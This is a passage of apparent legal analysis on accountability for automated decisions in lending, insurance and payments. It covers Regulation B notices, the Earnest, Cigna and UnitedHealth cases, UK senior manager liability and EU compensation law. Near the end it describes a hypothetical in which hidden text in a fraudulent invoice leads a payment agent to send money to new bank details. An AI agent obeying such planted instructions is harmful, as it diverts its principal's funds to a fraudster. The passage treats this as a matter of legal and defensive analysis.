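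Regulation B excuses an inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical error if the lender had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it. This might cover the mistake of a reviewer who knew the right reason but clicked on the line below it. A lender whose list of reasons omits the right one probably would not be excused, because the list makes the error inevitable.

The duty to give reasons applies whether a person or a machine refused the loan. In this respect it is broader than the European right to an explanation, which a lender may avoid by showing meaningful human involvement.

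### The withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In the first, from May 2022, it told lenders that they must give precise reasons even if their model is too opaque for them to identify those reasons, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains. In the second, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI may not pick reasons from the bureau's sample form when none of them accurately describes the real reason.

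Neither circular remains in effect. The CFPB withdrew the first on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the bureau withdrew multiple items on notices for AI-based refusals, evidently including the second circular. The bureau said it might reissue some of the withdrawn guidance.

The withdrawals did not change the law that the circulars interpreted. ECOA and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and neither makes an exception for opaque models. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of them to adverse action notices. Lenders have lost a clear statement of the bureau's view and probably have less reason to fear that the bureau will enforce it. Applicants can still sue for their losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive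 damages, and states can bring their own cases.

### Unequal effects without intent

Disparate impact is discrimination shown by a rule's unequal effects on groups, without proof of intent. Suppose 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people apply to the lender, and its model approves 560 of the Black applicants and 700 of the white applicants. Without the college default rate as a factor, it would have approved 640 and 690. The factor widened the gap in approval rates from 5 percentage points to 14, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

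Reviewers who read one file at a time are unlikely to notice this. Under the traditional test, the lender could defend its use of the college default rate by showing that the rate served a legitimate business need and that no method with less unequal results would have met that need equally well. That defence would fail if a model without the rate predicted repayment just as accurately.

Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has expressly stated that ECOA does not provide for disparate impact liability. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using the theory in supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. The bureau had never taken that position on ECOA in the nearly 50 years since the Act's enactment, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B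 Overhaul* (2026). It received about 64,500 comments and said most opposed the change. Opponents included state attorneys general and members of Congress, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

A lender would take a risk if it stopped testing its models because of this rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and since 2024 federal courts have had to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency. A later administration could also reverse the rule. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, a separate statute that covers mortgages, and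 the CFPB cannot undo that by amending Regulation B. States also have their own laws, and Massachusetts had already used its law against a lender.

### Earnest: when the reviewers are part of the problem

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced on 10 July 2025 that Earnest Operations, a student lender, had agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025)). The allegations below come from the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which records the settlement. Earnest denied them, and no court ruled on them.

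Earnest's models scored applicants and recommended whether to lend and at what rate. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception, but in practice individual underwriters could override the model on both approval and price until 2018. Earnest had no written rules for when to override the model and no established way to record overrides. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to balance them. An underwriter could, for example, offer an applicant who worked at a top law firm a better rate than the score justified. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases. Some applicants with similar finances got different results.

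These underwriters had the authority to change outcomes, which data protection regulators treat as a sign of meaningful involvement. The attorney general alleged that their use of that authority was itself unfair or deceptive. Some of the inconsistency may also have passed into software. People chose the variables and weights in Earnest's model for refinancing student loans on a hunch about what predicted default. Earnest then designed a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions.

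Until September 2017, the refinancing model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college as a variable. The attorney general alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused anyone without at least a green card before assessing their ability to repay. It had not tested its models for disparate impact. Its policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion complied with its fair lending policy, but the officer never received a certificate.

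The allegations about notices closely resemble the example of the reviewer who could not see the scorecard. Employees who refused an application chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu left out educational factors that had lowered applicants' scores, so employees selected something else. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When it failed to produce a specific one, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the application, without knowing how that model had reached its result. The employee's involvement therefore made the notice look complete but did not make it more accurate.

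Under the settlement, Earnest must:

- test its models and automatic refusal rules for fair lending problems every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff
- set up an algorithmic oversight team with a chairperson, and let anyone at the company report concerns about bias to it without repercussions
- keep an inventory of its underwriting models, with the data used to train and test them, their parameters, their dates of use and their test results
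- document every underwriting decision, including those made by people, and keep the records for four years
- use interpretable models for underwriting, and be able to check each reason on each notice
- stop using college default rates and school rankings in its models

Earnest must also train its underwriters in fair lending law and control their overrides. It must report to the attorney general after an initial review and any corrections, and then every year for three more years. None of these terms requires a person to approve a refusal. The settlement treats human discretion as another source of risk, which Earnest must document and test along with its models.

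The 2026 change to Regulation B weakens only part of the attorney general's case. She alleged that using the college default rate violated ECOA and was also an unfair practice under the Massachusetts consumer protection statute. The CFPB's interpretation of ECOA does not control the meaning of a state statute, so a lender that no longer expects a disparate-impact case from the CFPB could still face a similar one from a state.

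### Cigna: does a signature make it the doctor's decision?

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether Cigna's list pairs the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If it does not, the system sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial.

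According to Cigna's internal documents, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test found a deficiency, but Cigna denied the claim, calling the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no previous deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so about 285,000 out of 300,000 denials would go unappealed.

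Cigna disputes much of this account. In a public reply, it says PxDx is simple code-matching software that involves no AI or algorithms and speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. By its account, the software automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna also says that nobody goes without care, because the review happens after treatment, and that a doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with a corrected code. It adds that in-network providers should not bill patients for the unpaid amount, and that the savings go to its clients. The 94% figure is compatible with ProPublica's numbers. If the other 6% came to 300,000 claims, PxDx would have checked about five million.

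Most of this reply is about whether the denials were correct. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, similarly told ProPublica that the system was a cheap way to identify claims the company had a right to deny. He may be right about many of them, since a vitamin D test is not always necessary. But Cigna's policies allegedly promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. A patient could hold Cigna to that promise even if a careful doctor would also have denied the claim.

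The main ruling so far accepts this distinction. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd issued the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. But he let three of them pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty under ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans, by not following the plans' terms on who decides.

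Cigna argued that it had followed the plan's terms because its doctors used the system and approved the denials. Drozd held that the plan could not be read that way, even if Cigna had discretion to interpret it. A plan that requires a medical director's determination does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

Two patients could also sue under California's unfair competition law. They relied on a state statute that allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. On the facts alleged, Drozd concluded that PxDx itself made the denials, and that doctors could not even oversee it in the 1.2 seconds they spent on a request. He also rejected Cigna's argument that ERISA overrode this claim, because the statute regulates insurance and ERISA leaves such laws in place.

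At that stage a judge must assume that the factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna did any of this. Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it says that its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they sign. If the evidence supports that account, a court will have to decide whether that limited review counts as a doctor's determination. The 2025 ruling gives little guidance on that question, because a doctor who reads two codes and a policy does more than push a button but still has not read the patient's history.

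Three patients, including the lead plaintiff, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, lost these claims because they lacked evidence that PxDx had handled their cases. A Cigna medical officer testified that every PxDx denial produces a particular kind of letter and that these patients had none. They offered no evidence to the contrary. Even for the remaining patients, the clearest remedy is an order that Cigna change its process, which would not by itself require Cigna to pay their bills.

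By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth's promise that clinicians would decide

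A Minnesota case raises a similar question about nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies used the tool to deny coverage in violation of their insurance agreements. The plans were Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide federal health coverage, mainly to older people. Two claims have survived, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025).

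Here too, much depends on the company's own documents. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that UnitedHealth said in its plan materials that clinicians would make coverage decisions, so the plaintiffs could seek evidence on whether they did. UnitedHealth denies that its tool, nH Predict, makes coverage decisions. It asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the tool had acted "in place of physician medical directors" in the named plaintiffs' cases. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a much wider set of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

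The lawsuit is best known for the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That claim was circulating again on social media in September 2026 (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). The complaint derives this figure from the share of appealed denials that were reversed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be much lower. No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise.

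### What states now require

California has since made its rule on medical decisions more explicit. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when a health insurer uses AI, an algorithm "or other software tool" to review whether care is medically necessary. The tool may not itself deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must decide whether the care is necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances.

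Under this wording, Cigna would gain little by proving that PxDx is not an algorithm, since code-matching software is still a software tool. The wording also specifies what the professional has to consider, and a doctor who signs off on a batch of 50 unopened files has not considered it. An insurer can still let software approve claims. However, ERISA generally prevents states from applying their insurance laws to employers that fund their own health plans, which leaves a large gap in the law's coverage.

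The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state regulators, took a broader approach in a model bulletin of December 2023, which around half the states have adopted. The bulletin covers all kinds of insurance and restates that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing law, including the rules on unfair discrimination and claims handling. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme for governing its AI systems, including those it buys. How strict the controls should be depends partly on how much people are involved in the final decision, but the bulletin does not excuse an unlawful decision just because a person made it.

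Colorado has regulated insurers' results more directly since 2021, when it prohibited them from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics. Its general AI law, passed in 2024, also covered lending, but the legislature postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions. The new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, entitles people who receive an adverse decision to an explanation and lets them correct wrong data and request human review. A lender that offered a refused borrower this review would still have to send an adverse action notice with the correct reasons.

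## When is a senior manager personally liable for an AI failure?

In the cases described so far, the firms paid nearly all the penalties. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime also lets regulators penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The regime has no special rules for AI, and regulators have yet to explain which steps are reasonable when a system acts on its own or changes without the manager's knowledge.

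### Putting a name to each activity

The regime has applied to banks since 7 March 2016, and the government later extended it to insurers and most other regulated firms. A firm needs a regulator's approval for each senior manager and must submit a statement of responsibilities setting out what that person is accountable for. The firm itself certifies that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Conduct rules apply to almost everyone at the firm.

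No firm has to appoint a senior manager for AI. The FCA and the PRA told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that they saw no need for such a role, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Technology therefore usually falls to the chief operations officer, and risk controls to the chief risk officer. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that other managers could escape liability by pointing to these two, because whoever runs lending or claims is responsible for what happens to customers there, even if software makes the decisions. David Geale, an FCA executive director, similarly told the Treasury Committee that somebody is always "on the hook", and that it could be the head of a business unit (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

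Suppose the lender that wrongly refused 300 self-employed applicants because of a software update operates in the UK. The head of lending was responsible for the refusals, the chief operations officer for installing the update, and the chief risk officer for the testing that missed the fault. The FCA could pursue all three, but it would need a separate case against each.

### What the regulator has to prove

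The Financial Services and Markets Act gives regulators two routes. Under the duty of responsibility, they must prove that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach happened
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing

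The regulator bears the burden of proof on all three. Under a law passed in 2013, managers would have had to prove that they took reasonable steps, but Parliament replaced that rule in 2016. Managers still have good reason to record how they assessed a model, because if the firm's files show only that they approved it, the regulator already has much of its case.

The other route to liability is through the conduct rules, which require senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is effectively controlled and complies with regulation. Here the breach is the manager's own failure to take those steps. The FCA's guidance emphasises personal culpability, meaning that the manager acted deliberately or fell below a standard that was reasonable in the circumstances.

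By either route, the dispute will usually be about whether the manager acted reasonably. Under its enforcement guidance, the FCA considers what a competent manager would have done in the same role at the time, without hindsight. Its listed factors include what the manager knew or should have known, how they responded to warning signs, and whether they delegated to someone capable and supervised them. The PRA lists similar factors, including whether the manager questioned management information and sought expert advice. These factors overlap with the American supervisor's defence, which also depends on workable procedures and attention to warnings.

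The law firm Addleshaw Goddard offers a difficult example. A manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, although advisers have warned that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. It gives 95% of customers the same result as before but fails the other 5% badly. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable.

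A senior manager's liability probably depends more on what they did after approving the tool than on the approval itself, because the duty also covers steps to stop a breach continuing. If a lender used this tool on 20,000 applications a month, it would fail 1,000 people in that time. A manager who checked results weekly and suspended the tool within the first month would be in a much better position than one who learned of the problem from the ombudsman after a year, when the tool had failed 12,000 customers.

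### Carlos Abarca and the supplier's letter

The closest precedent is a failed IT project that involved no AI. TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, still ran on the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, when the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015. TSB decided to move to a new platform, which Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, together called SABIS, would build and operate. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the relationship with SABIS and had been chief executive of its Spanish company before he joined TSB.

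TSB switched platforms over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred intact, but many customers could not use their accounts online, by phone or in branches. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it. Returning to the old platform was practically impossible.

SABIS relied on 85 suppliers of its own, with which TSB had no direct contracts for this work. On 5 April, Abarca received a letter from SABIS answering a request for "comfort" about the new platform. SABIS wrote that a few tests remained but it expected no cause for concern, and that three of the four suppliers it considered critical had confirmed they were ready. It had asked them only the day before. The fourth confirmed on 10 April.

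The PRA concluded that these confirmations were partly expectations and good intentions rather than facts about completed work, and that all but one had tasks or tests outstanding. On 17 April, Abarca nevertheless attested that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied its confirmation "can be relied upon". The attestation took up one paragraph of a 972-page memo to the board. The board's papers did not include the letter itself, which contained the caveats.

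The PRA's final notice on Abarca (2023) identifies several things he should have questioned:

- **The suppliers' confirmations.** He did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically or had simply passed them on.
- **The unfinished work.** He had almost two weeks before the board's decision to ask for an updated letter, and did not.
- **SABIS's record.** Some services had moved to the new platform early and had gone wrong. Abarca had helped write a report on these problems in October 2017, but did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS.
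- **Hidden risks.** TSB's chief risk officer had warned that the bank could not see what risks SABIS's suppliers posed, and SABIS acknowledged that this might be true.

Abarca had not been reckless. He had played a key part in postponing the move from November 2017, and outside consultants had written more than 40 reports on the project. The PRA made no finding of dishonesty, but it judged that his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job. Since this test allows a range of responses, a manager is not liable merely because a colleague would have acted differently.

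The PRA set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then cut it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled. TSB had paid the PRA and the FCA £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England, nearly 600 times as much.

The case is a limited precedent. The PRA used the conduct rules, so it did not have to meet the three-part test for the duty of responsibility, and because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The findings also concerned an assurance he personally gave. In *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, the law firm Macfarlanes wondered whether a regulator would hold a manager liable for failings by their subordinates.

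### From an IT supplier to an AI vendor

Applying the PRA's reasoning to an AI vendor is an inference, because the PRA was not considering AI. Suppose the lender's head of lending wants to buy a credit model. The vendor writes that its model has performed well elsewhere, that it expects similar results here, and that it will finish testing for bias next week. The vendor's product depends on another company's language model, and that company has assured the vendor that the model is reliable.

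If she tells the board that the vendor has confirmed the model is fair, she repeats Abarca's mistake almost exactly by presenting an expectation as a fact and leaving out the caveat. The case suggests that she should wait for the bias results, ask what the vendor did to check the other company's model, and show the board the letter itself. She can also run the model on 1,000 of the lender's own past applications and compare its recommendations with careful decisions by experienced underwriters, which doesn't depend on the vendor's honesty.

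But she has less leverage over her supplier than Abarca had. SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB and built the platform for it, while a large AI company may tell a small lender almost nothing. Addleshaw Goddard accepts that detailed checks on a proprietary "black box" may not be realistic. This might excuse her for not inspecting the model's workings, but it is less likely to excuse her for letting a model she could not assess refuse loans when she could have limited it to summarising documents. The PRA's position in Abarca's case was that senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities.

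Frequent model updates make the comparison harder still. Abarca needed an assurance that held for one weekend, but if a vendor updates its model weekly, an assurance can be out of date within a week. At 6,000 refusals a month, the lender refuses about 1,400 people between updates. Nobody could repeat a full validation that often. The head of lending could have the same 1,000 past applications run automatically through each new version and block any version that refused noticeably more people in a particular group. She would also need a contract that let the lender delay an update. These steps look reasonable, but a manager who took them could not yet be sure that the FCA would agree.

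### The argument over guidance

Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive, led the regulator's review of AI in retail finance. Early in 2026, according to the blog Burning Cost's *FCA long term AI review* (2026), he asked what "reasonable steps" means when a firm's pricing model includes components the firm did not build and updates on a schedule it did not approve. He left the question for his review to answer.

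The Treasury Committee's report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, concluded that regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance a senior manager needs before being answerable for harm that AI causes. The committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess opaque tools. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told it that only 34% of management felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they used.

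The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA replied in April. According to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026), all three rejected the committee's charge that they were taking a "wait and see" approach and emphasised that existing rules apply to AI.

Geale had defended this position before the committee by arguing that technology moves too fast for prescriptive rules. His supervisors would look at what a firm designed a product to achieve, what customers actually got, and what controls the firm had, but he did not expect them to read a model's code. This partly answers the committee, because it implies that a manager need not understand every detail of a model if she knows what results to expect and tests for them. It leaves open how much testing is enough and how often she should repeat it.

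The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that uncertainty about who is accountable for third-party AI tools has already made some firms hold back from using them. The committee heard similar evidence and saw it as a reason for guidance. Geale also observed that firms were moving cautiously because somebody was accountable, but he saw this as evidence that the regime was working. Clearer guidance would help managers tell when such caution is useful, as with a tool that would refuse loans, and when it is mostly wasteful, as with one that would take minutes of meetings.

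The FCA's Mills Review appeared on 6 July. It sorts uses of AI by the role left to the person, and judges how well the senior managers regime copes with each:

| Role of the person | What the AI does | How the regime copes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Well |
| Collaborator | Works alongside the person | Well |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Well, though the person may need to challenge the output |
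| Approver | Prepares an action for the person to authorise | Accountability is clear, but oversight becomes harder |
| Observer | Acts within limits while the person monitors | Meaningful control is hard to prove, and accountability is harder to exercise |

A human in the loop approves the AI's actions, and a human on the loop observes them. In the Review's assessment, the regime runs into difficulties even when someone approves every action. The lender's case illustrates why, because its reviewers were hurried and their approvals are evidence of little more than who signed.

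The Review warns that without guidance, opaque models and gradual changes in their behaviour could leave the FCA unable to identify who was actually responsible for an outcome. It also suggests that more transparent models and better testing tools could make reasonable steps easier to take, but it does not define those steps. Mills responded to the committee's call for guidance by recommending that the FCA clarify how managers can demonstrate reasonable steps. The Review also recommends that firms keep testing their systems after deployment. After it was published, the law firm CMS still described how the reasonable steps duty applies as an open question. The FCA's planned examples of good and poor practice may narrow that question.

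### A bill to lighten the regime

Parliament is considering changes to the regime. The government introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, and it had reached committee stage there by 9 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The law firm thought it could become law by the end of the year unless political changes delayed it. The government and regulators want to halve the burden on firms while keeping individual accountability "robust", in the words of HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*.

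Firms would only have to notify the regulator of appointments to some senior roles, instead of seeking approval. The bill would also remove the certification rules and the requirement for statements of responsibilities from the Act, and leave the FCA and the PRA to decide what to put in their own rulebooks.

None of the changes that Simmons & Simmons describes would alter the reasonable steps test. The change to statements of responsibilities could matter in an AI case, though, because the regulator has to prove that the manager was responsible for the activity that went wrong. If one department bought a credit model, another installed it and a third relied on it, each department's manager could plausibly deny responsibility for it. If the regulators required fewer or vaguer statements, they would find it harder to prove who was responsible.

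### Does personal responsibility defeat the "black box" defence?

Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, argue that regimes like this one are the best answer to opaque AI. They worry that a firm will blame a harmful result on a system that nobody understood or controlled. Since they doubt that outside supervisors can deal with this effectively, they would place the responsibility on people inside the firm. Managers would have to carry out due diligence on AI systems, make sure they are explainable, and set up committees to review them. The human in the article's subtitle, "Putting the Human in the Loop", is someone who answers for the system but need not approve each output.

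The argument has force because a named manager cannot deflect the regulator's questions by saying that the software decided. If she did not understand the model, the regulator can ask why she used it. Personal liability also affects people whom a corporate fine may not, a point the Mills Review makes about firms that pursue growth above all else and treat penalties as a business expense. TSB's shareholders ultimately bore its £48.65 million fine, but Abarca was personally liable for his fine of £81,620.

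A manager who is personally responsible can no longer say "the model did it", but she can still argue that no competent manager would have foreseen what it did. That argument is legitimate under a test of reasonable steps, and it is sometimes true. Only about a third of management claim to understand their models fully, so it would be hard to treat incomplete understanding as a breach in itself. A model's opacity is therefore still relevant to whether the manager acted reasonably.

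Buckley and colleagues count Australia among the places where financial regulation includes personal responsibility. Its current law, the Financial Accountability Regime, has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. As in the UK, firms must identify accountable individuals, who have to take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial law. UK regulators can fine a manager who fails in this duty, while Australian regulators can disqualify her but have no equivalent direct fine. Instead, her employer must generally defer at least 40% of her variable pay for four years, and reduce that pay if she breaches her duties. On a bonus of A$500,000, at least A$200,000 would stay at risk. This could cost her more than Abarca's fine, but it relies on the firm to penalise its own executive, and a firm that wants to keep her has an incentive to find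 her steps reasonable.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, gives a reason to be wary of blaming individuals. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the people who operate automated systems to a car's crumple zone. A crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, whereas the operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over. One of her examples is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand.

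Her description fits the lender's four reviewers well, because they sign every refusal but chose neither the model nor the time allowed for each file. It fits senior managers less well, since they usually decide whether to buy a system, what it may do and how many people check it. Blaming the head of lending instead of a reviewer moves responsibility towards the person with more control. Abarca was not a crumple zone either. He could have asked for another letter or told the board about the caveats, and he had already helped to postpone the project once.

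A senior manager can nonetheless end up in the reviewers' position. Suppose a new head of lending inherits a five-year contract with a vendor that updates its model without notice, and the board refuses to pay for testing. A regulator that ignored these limits would be punishing her for other people's choices, but if it took them into account, it might find that she, her predecessor and the chief risk officer had each acted reasonably, and nobody would be personally liable for the harm. Her best protection is to tell the board in writing that she cannot test the model and ask for permission to suspend it. If the directors refuse, the regulator has reason to ask whether they took reasonable steps themselves.

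## Who bears the customer's loss when an automated decision goes wrong?

Fining a firm or a manager does not compensate the customer, because the money normally goes to the state. To recover her loss, she needs a claim of her own against someone who can pay. Human supervision of the decision can determine whether a claim over a refused loan succeeds, but it matters much less when a bank pays out her money without her consent.

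### A loan that the lender should have granted

An applicant who is refused a loan has no contract to sue on. In the EU, her best claim is usually for compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. She must prove that the firm breached the regulation and that the breach caused her damage. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that non-financial damage, such as distress, need not be serious to qualify.

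Suppose an applicant scored 540 against a threshold of 580 because her file contained somebody else's €900 debt. Without that debt she would have scored 600 and got the loan. Instead she borrowed €10,000 elsewhere for three years, at 15% interest rather than 9%, and repaid it all at the end. The mistake cost her €1,800 in extra interest, and she can show how. If a careful reviewer would also have refused an applicant, she lost no money, even if her automated refusal was unlawful under Article 22. She could claim only for distress, and would have to prove it.

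A firm escapes liability only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. In *juris* (2024), a legal database company kept sending marketing to a lawyer who had objected to it, and blamed a staff member for not following instructions. The Court held that this was not enough, because a firm must make sure its staff follow its instructions. A lender therefore cannot avoid paying by showing that its manual told the reviewer to look for other people's debts and that she forgot.

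Good supervision helps the lender more at an earlier stage, when a court decides whether there was a breach. The GDPR requires firms to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. If the lender compared names, birth dates and addresses before it used the file, it could argue that it had met this requirement, and the applicant might have to claim against the credit agency instead. If both companies were responsible for damage from the same processing, she can claim the full amount from either, and they divide the cost between themselves afterwards.

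Article 82 protects only human beings. A sole trader can use it, but a limited company that the same model wrongly refused cannot.

### Why product liability law does not fill the gap

EU member states must bring the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains that it also provides for disclosure of evidence and for rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

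None of this helps a borrower who is refused a loan. The directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It also covers financial losses that result from such harm, such as the wages an injured person cannot earn. Its preamble states that pure economic loss, where the victim loses money without any such harm, does not by itself trigger liability, and neither do discrimination or invasions of privacy. Extra interest, a misdirected payment and a disastrous trade are all pure economic losses. The directive might apply in finance if an AI agent deleted a customer's family photographs while organising her bank statements, but such cases will be rare.

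The proposed AI Liability Directive would have come closer to helping customers. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, and could have covered financial loss wherever national law did. Courts could have ordered the user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it, and could sometimes have presumed that the user's fault caused the harmful output. The European Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and, according to Bauer, plans no successor.

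The limited company therefore has to rely on national law and usually has to prove everything itself, including what happened inside a model it has never seen. Its chances vary by country. French law allows claims for carelessly caused financial loss fairly freely, whereas the general German rule on negligence does not cover purely financial loss. Member states may diverge further. Italy adopted a decree on liability under the AI Act in September 2026, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. The abandoned directive might not have helped this company, because it excluded decisions that a person made with AI advice, and a lender with four reviewers could have relied on that exclusion.

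### A payment that an agent should not have made

Payment law protects customers more. If a customer did not authorise a payment, UK rules generally require her bank to refund it by the end of the next business day. She does not have to show that the bank was careless, and the bank cannot avoid the refund by showing that it supervised its systems well. If a bank's own agent misreads a message and sends £900 that the customer did not ask it to send, the bank bears the loss.

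Deciding who should pay is harder when the customer gave the agent its authority. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical very small business that lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent does so without the owner approving the payment or clicking on anything.

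Suppose the invoice was for £900. The loss could fall in three places:

| How the law classifies the payment | Who bears the £900 |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised | The business's bank |
| Authorised, but the result of a scam | The business's bank and the fraudster's bank, half each, apart from any excess the business has to pay |
| Authorised, and outside the scam rules | The business |

The bank would argue that the payment was authorised, because the Payment Services Regulations 2017 let a payer consent in advance without approving each transaction. The business would reply that it agreed to pay its suppliers, not to follow a fraudster's instructions. RUSI finds the rules unclear on how far this consent extends.

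The business might instead use the scam rules, which since October 2024 have required banks to reimburse consumers, charities and microbusinesses whom a fraudster tricks into sending money. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) explains that the sending and receiving banks share the cost equally, up to £85,000, and suggests that regulators might treat fraud on agents similarly. But the current definition requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only software. The business could therefore lose under both sets of rules, because the first excludes authorised payments and the second requires that a person was deceived.

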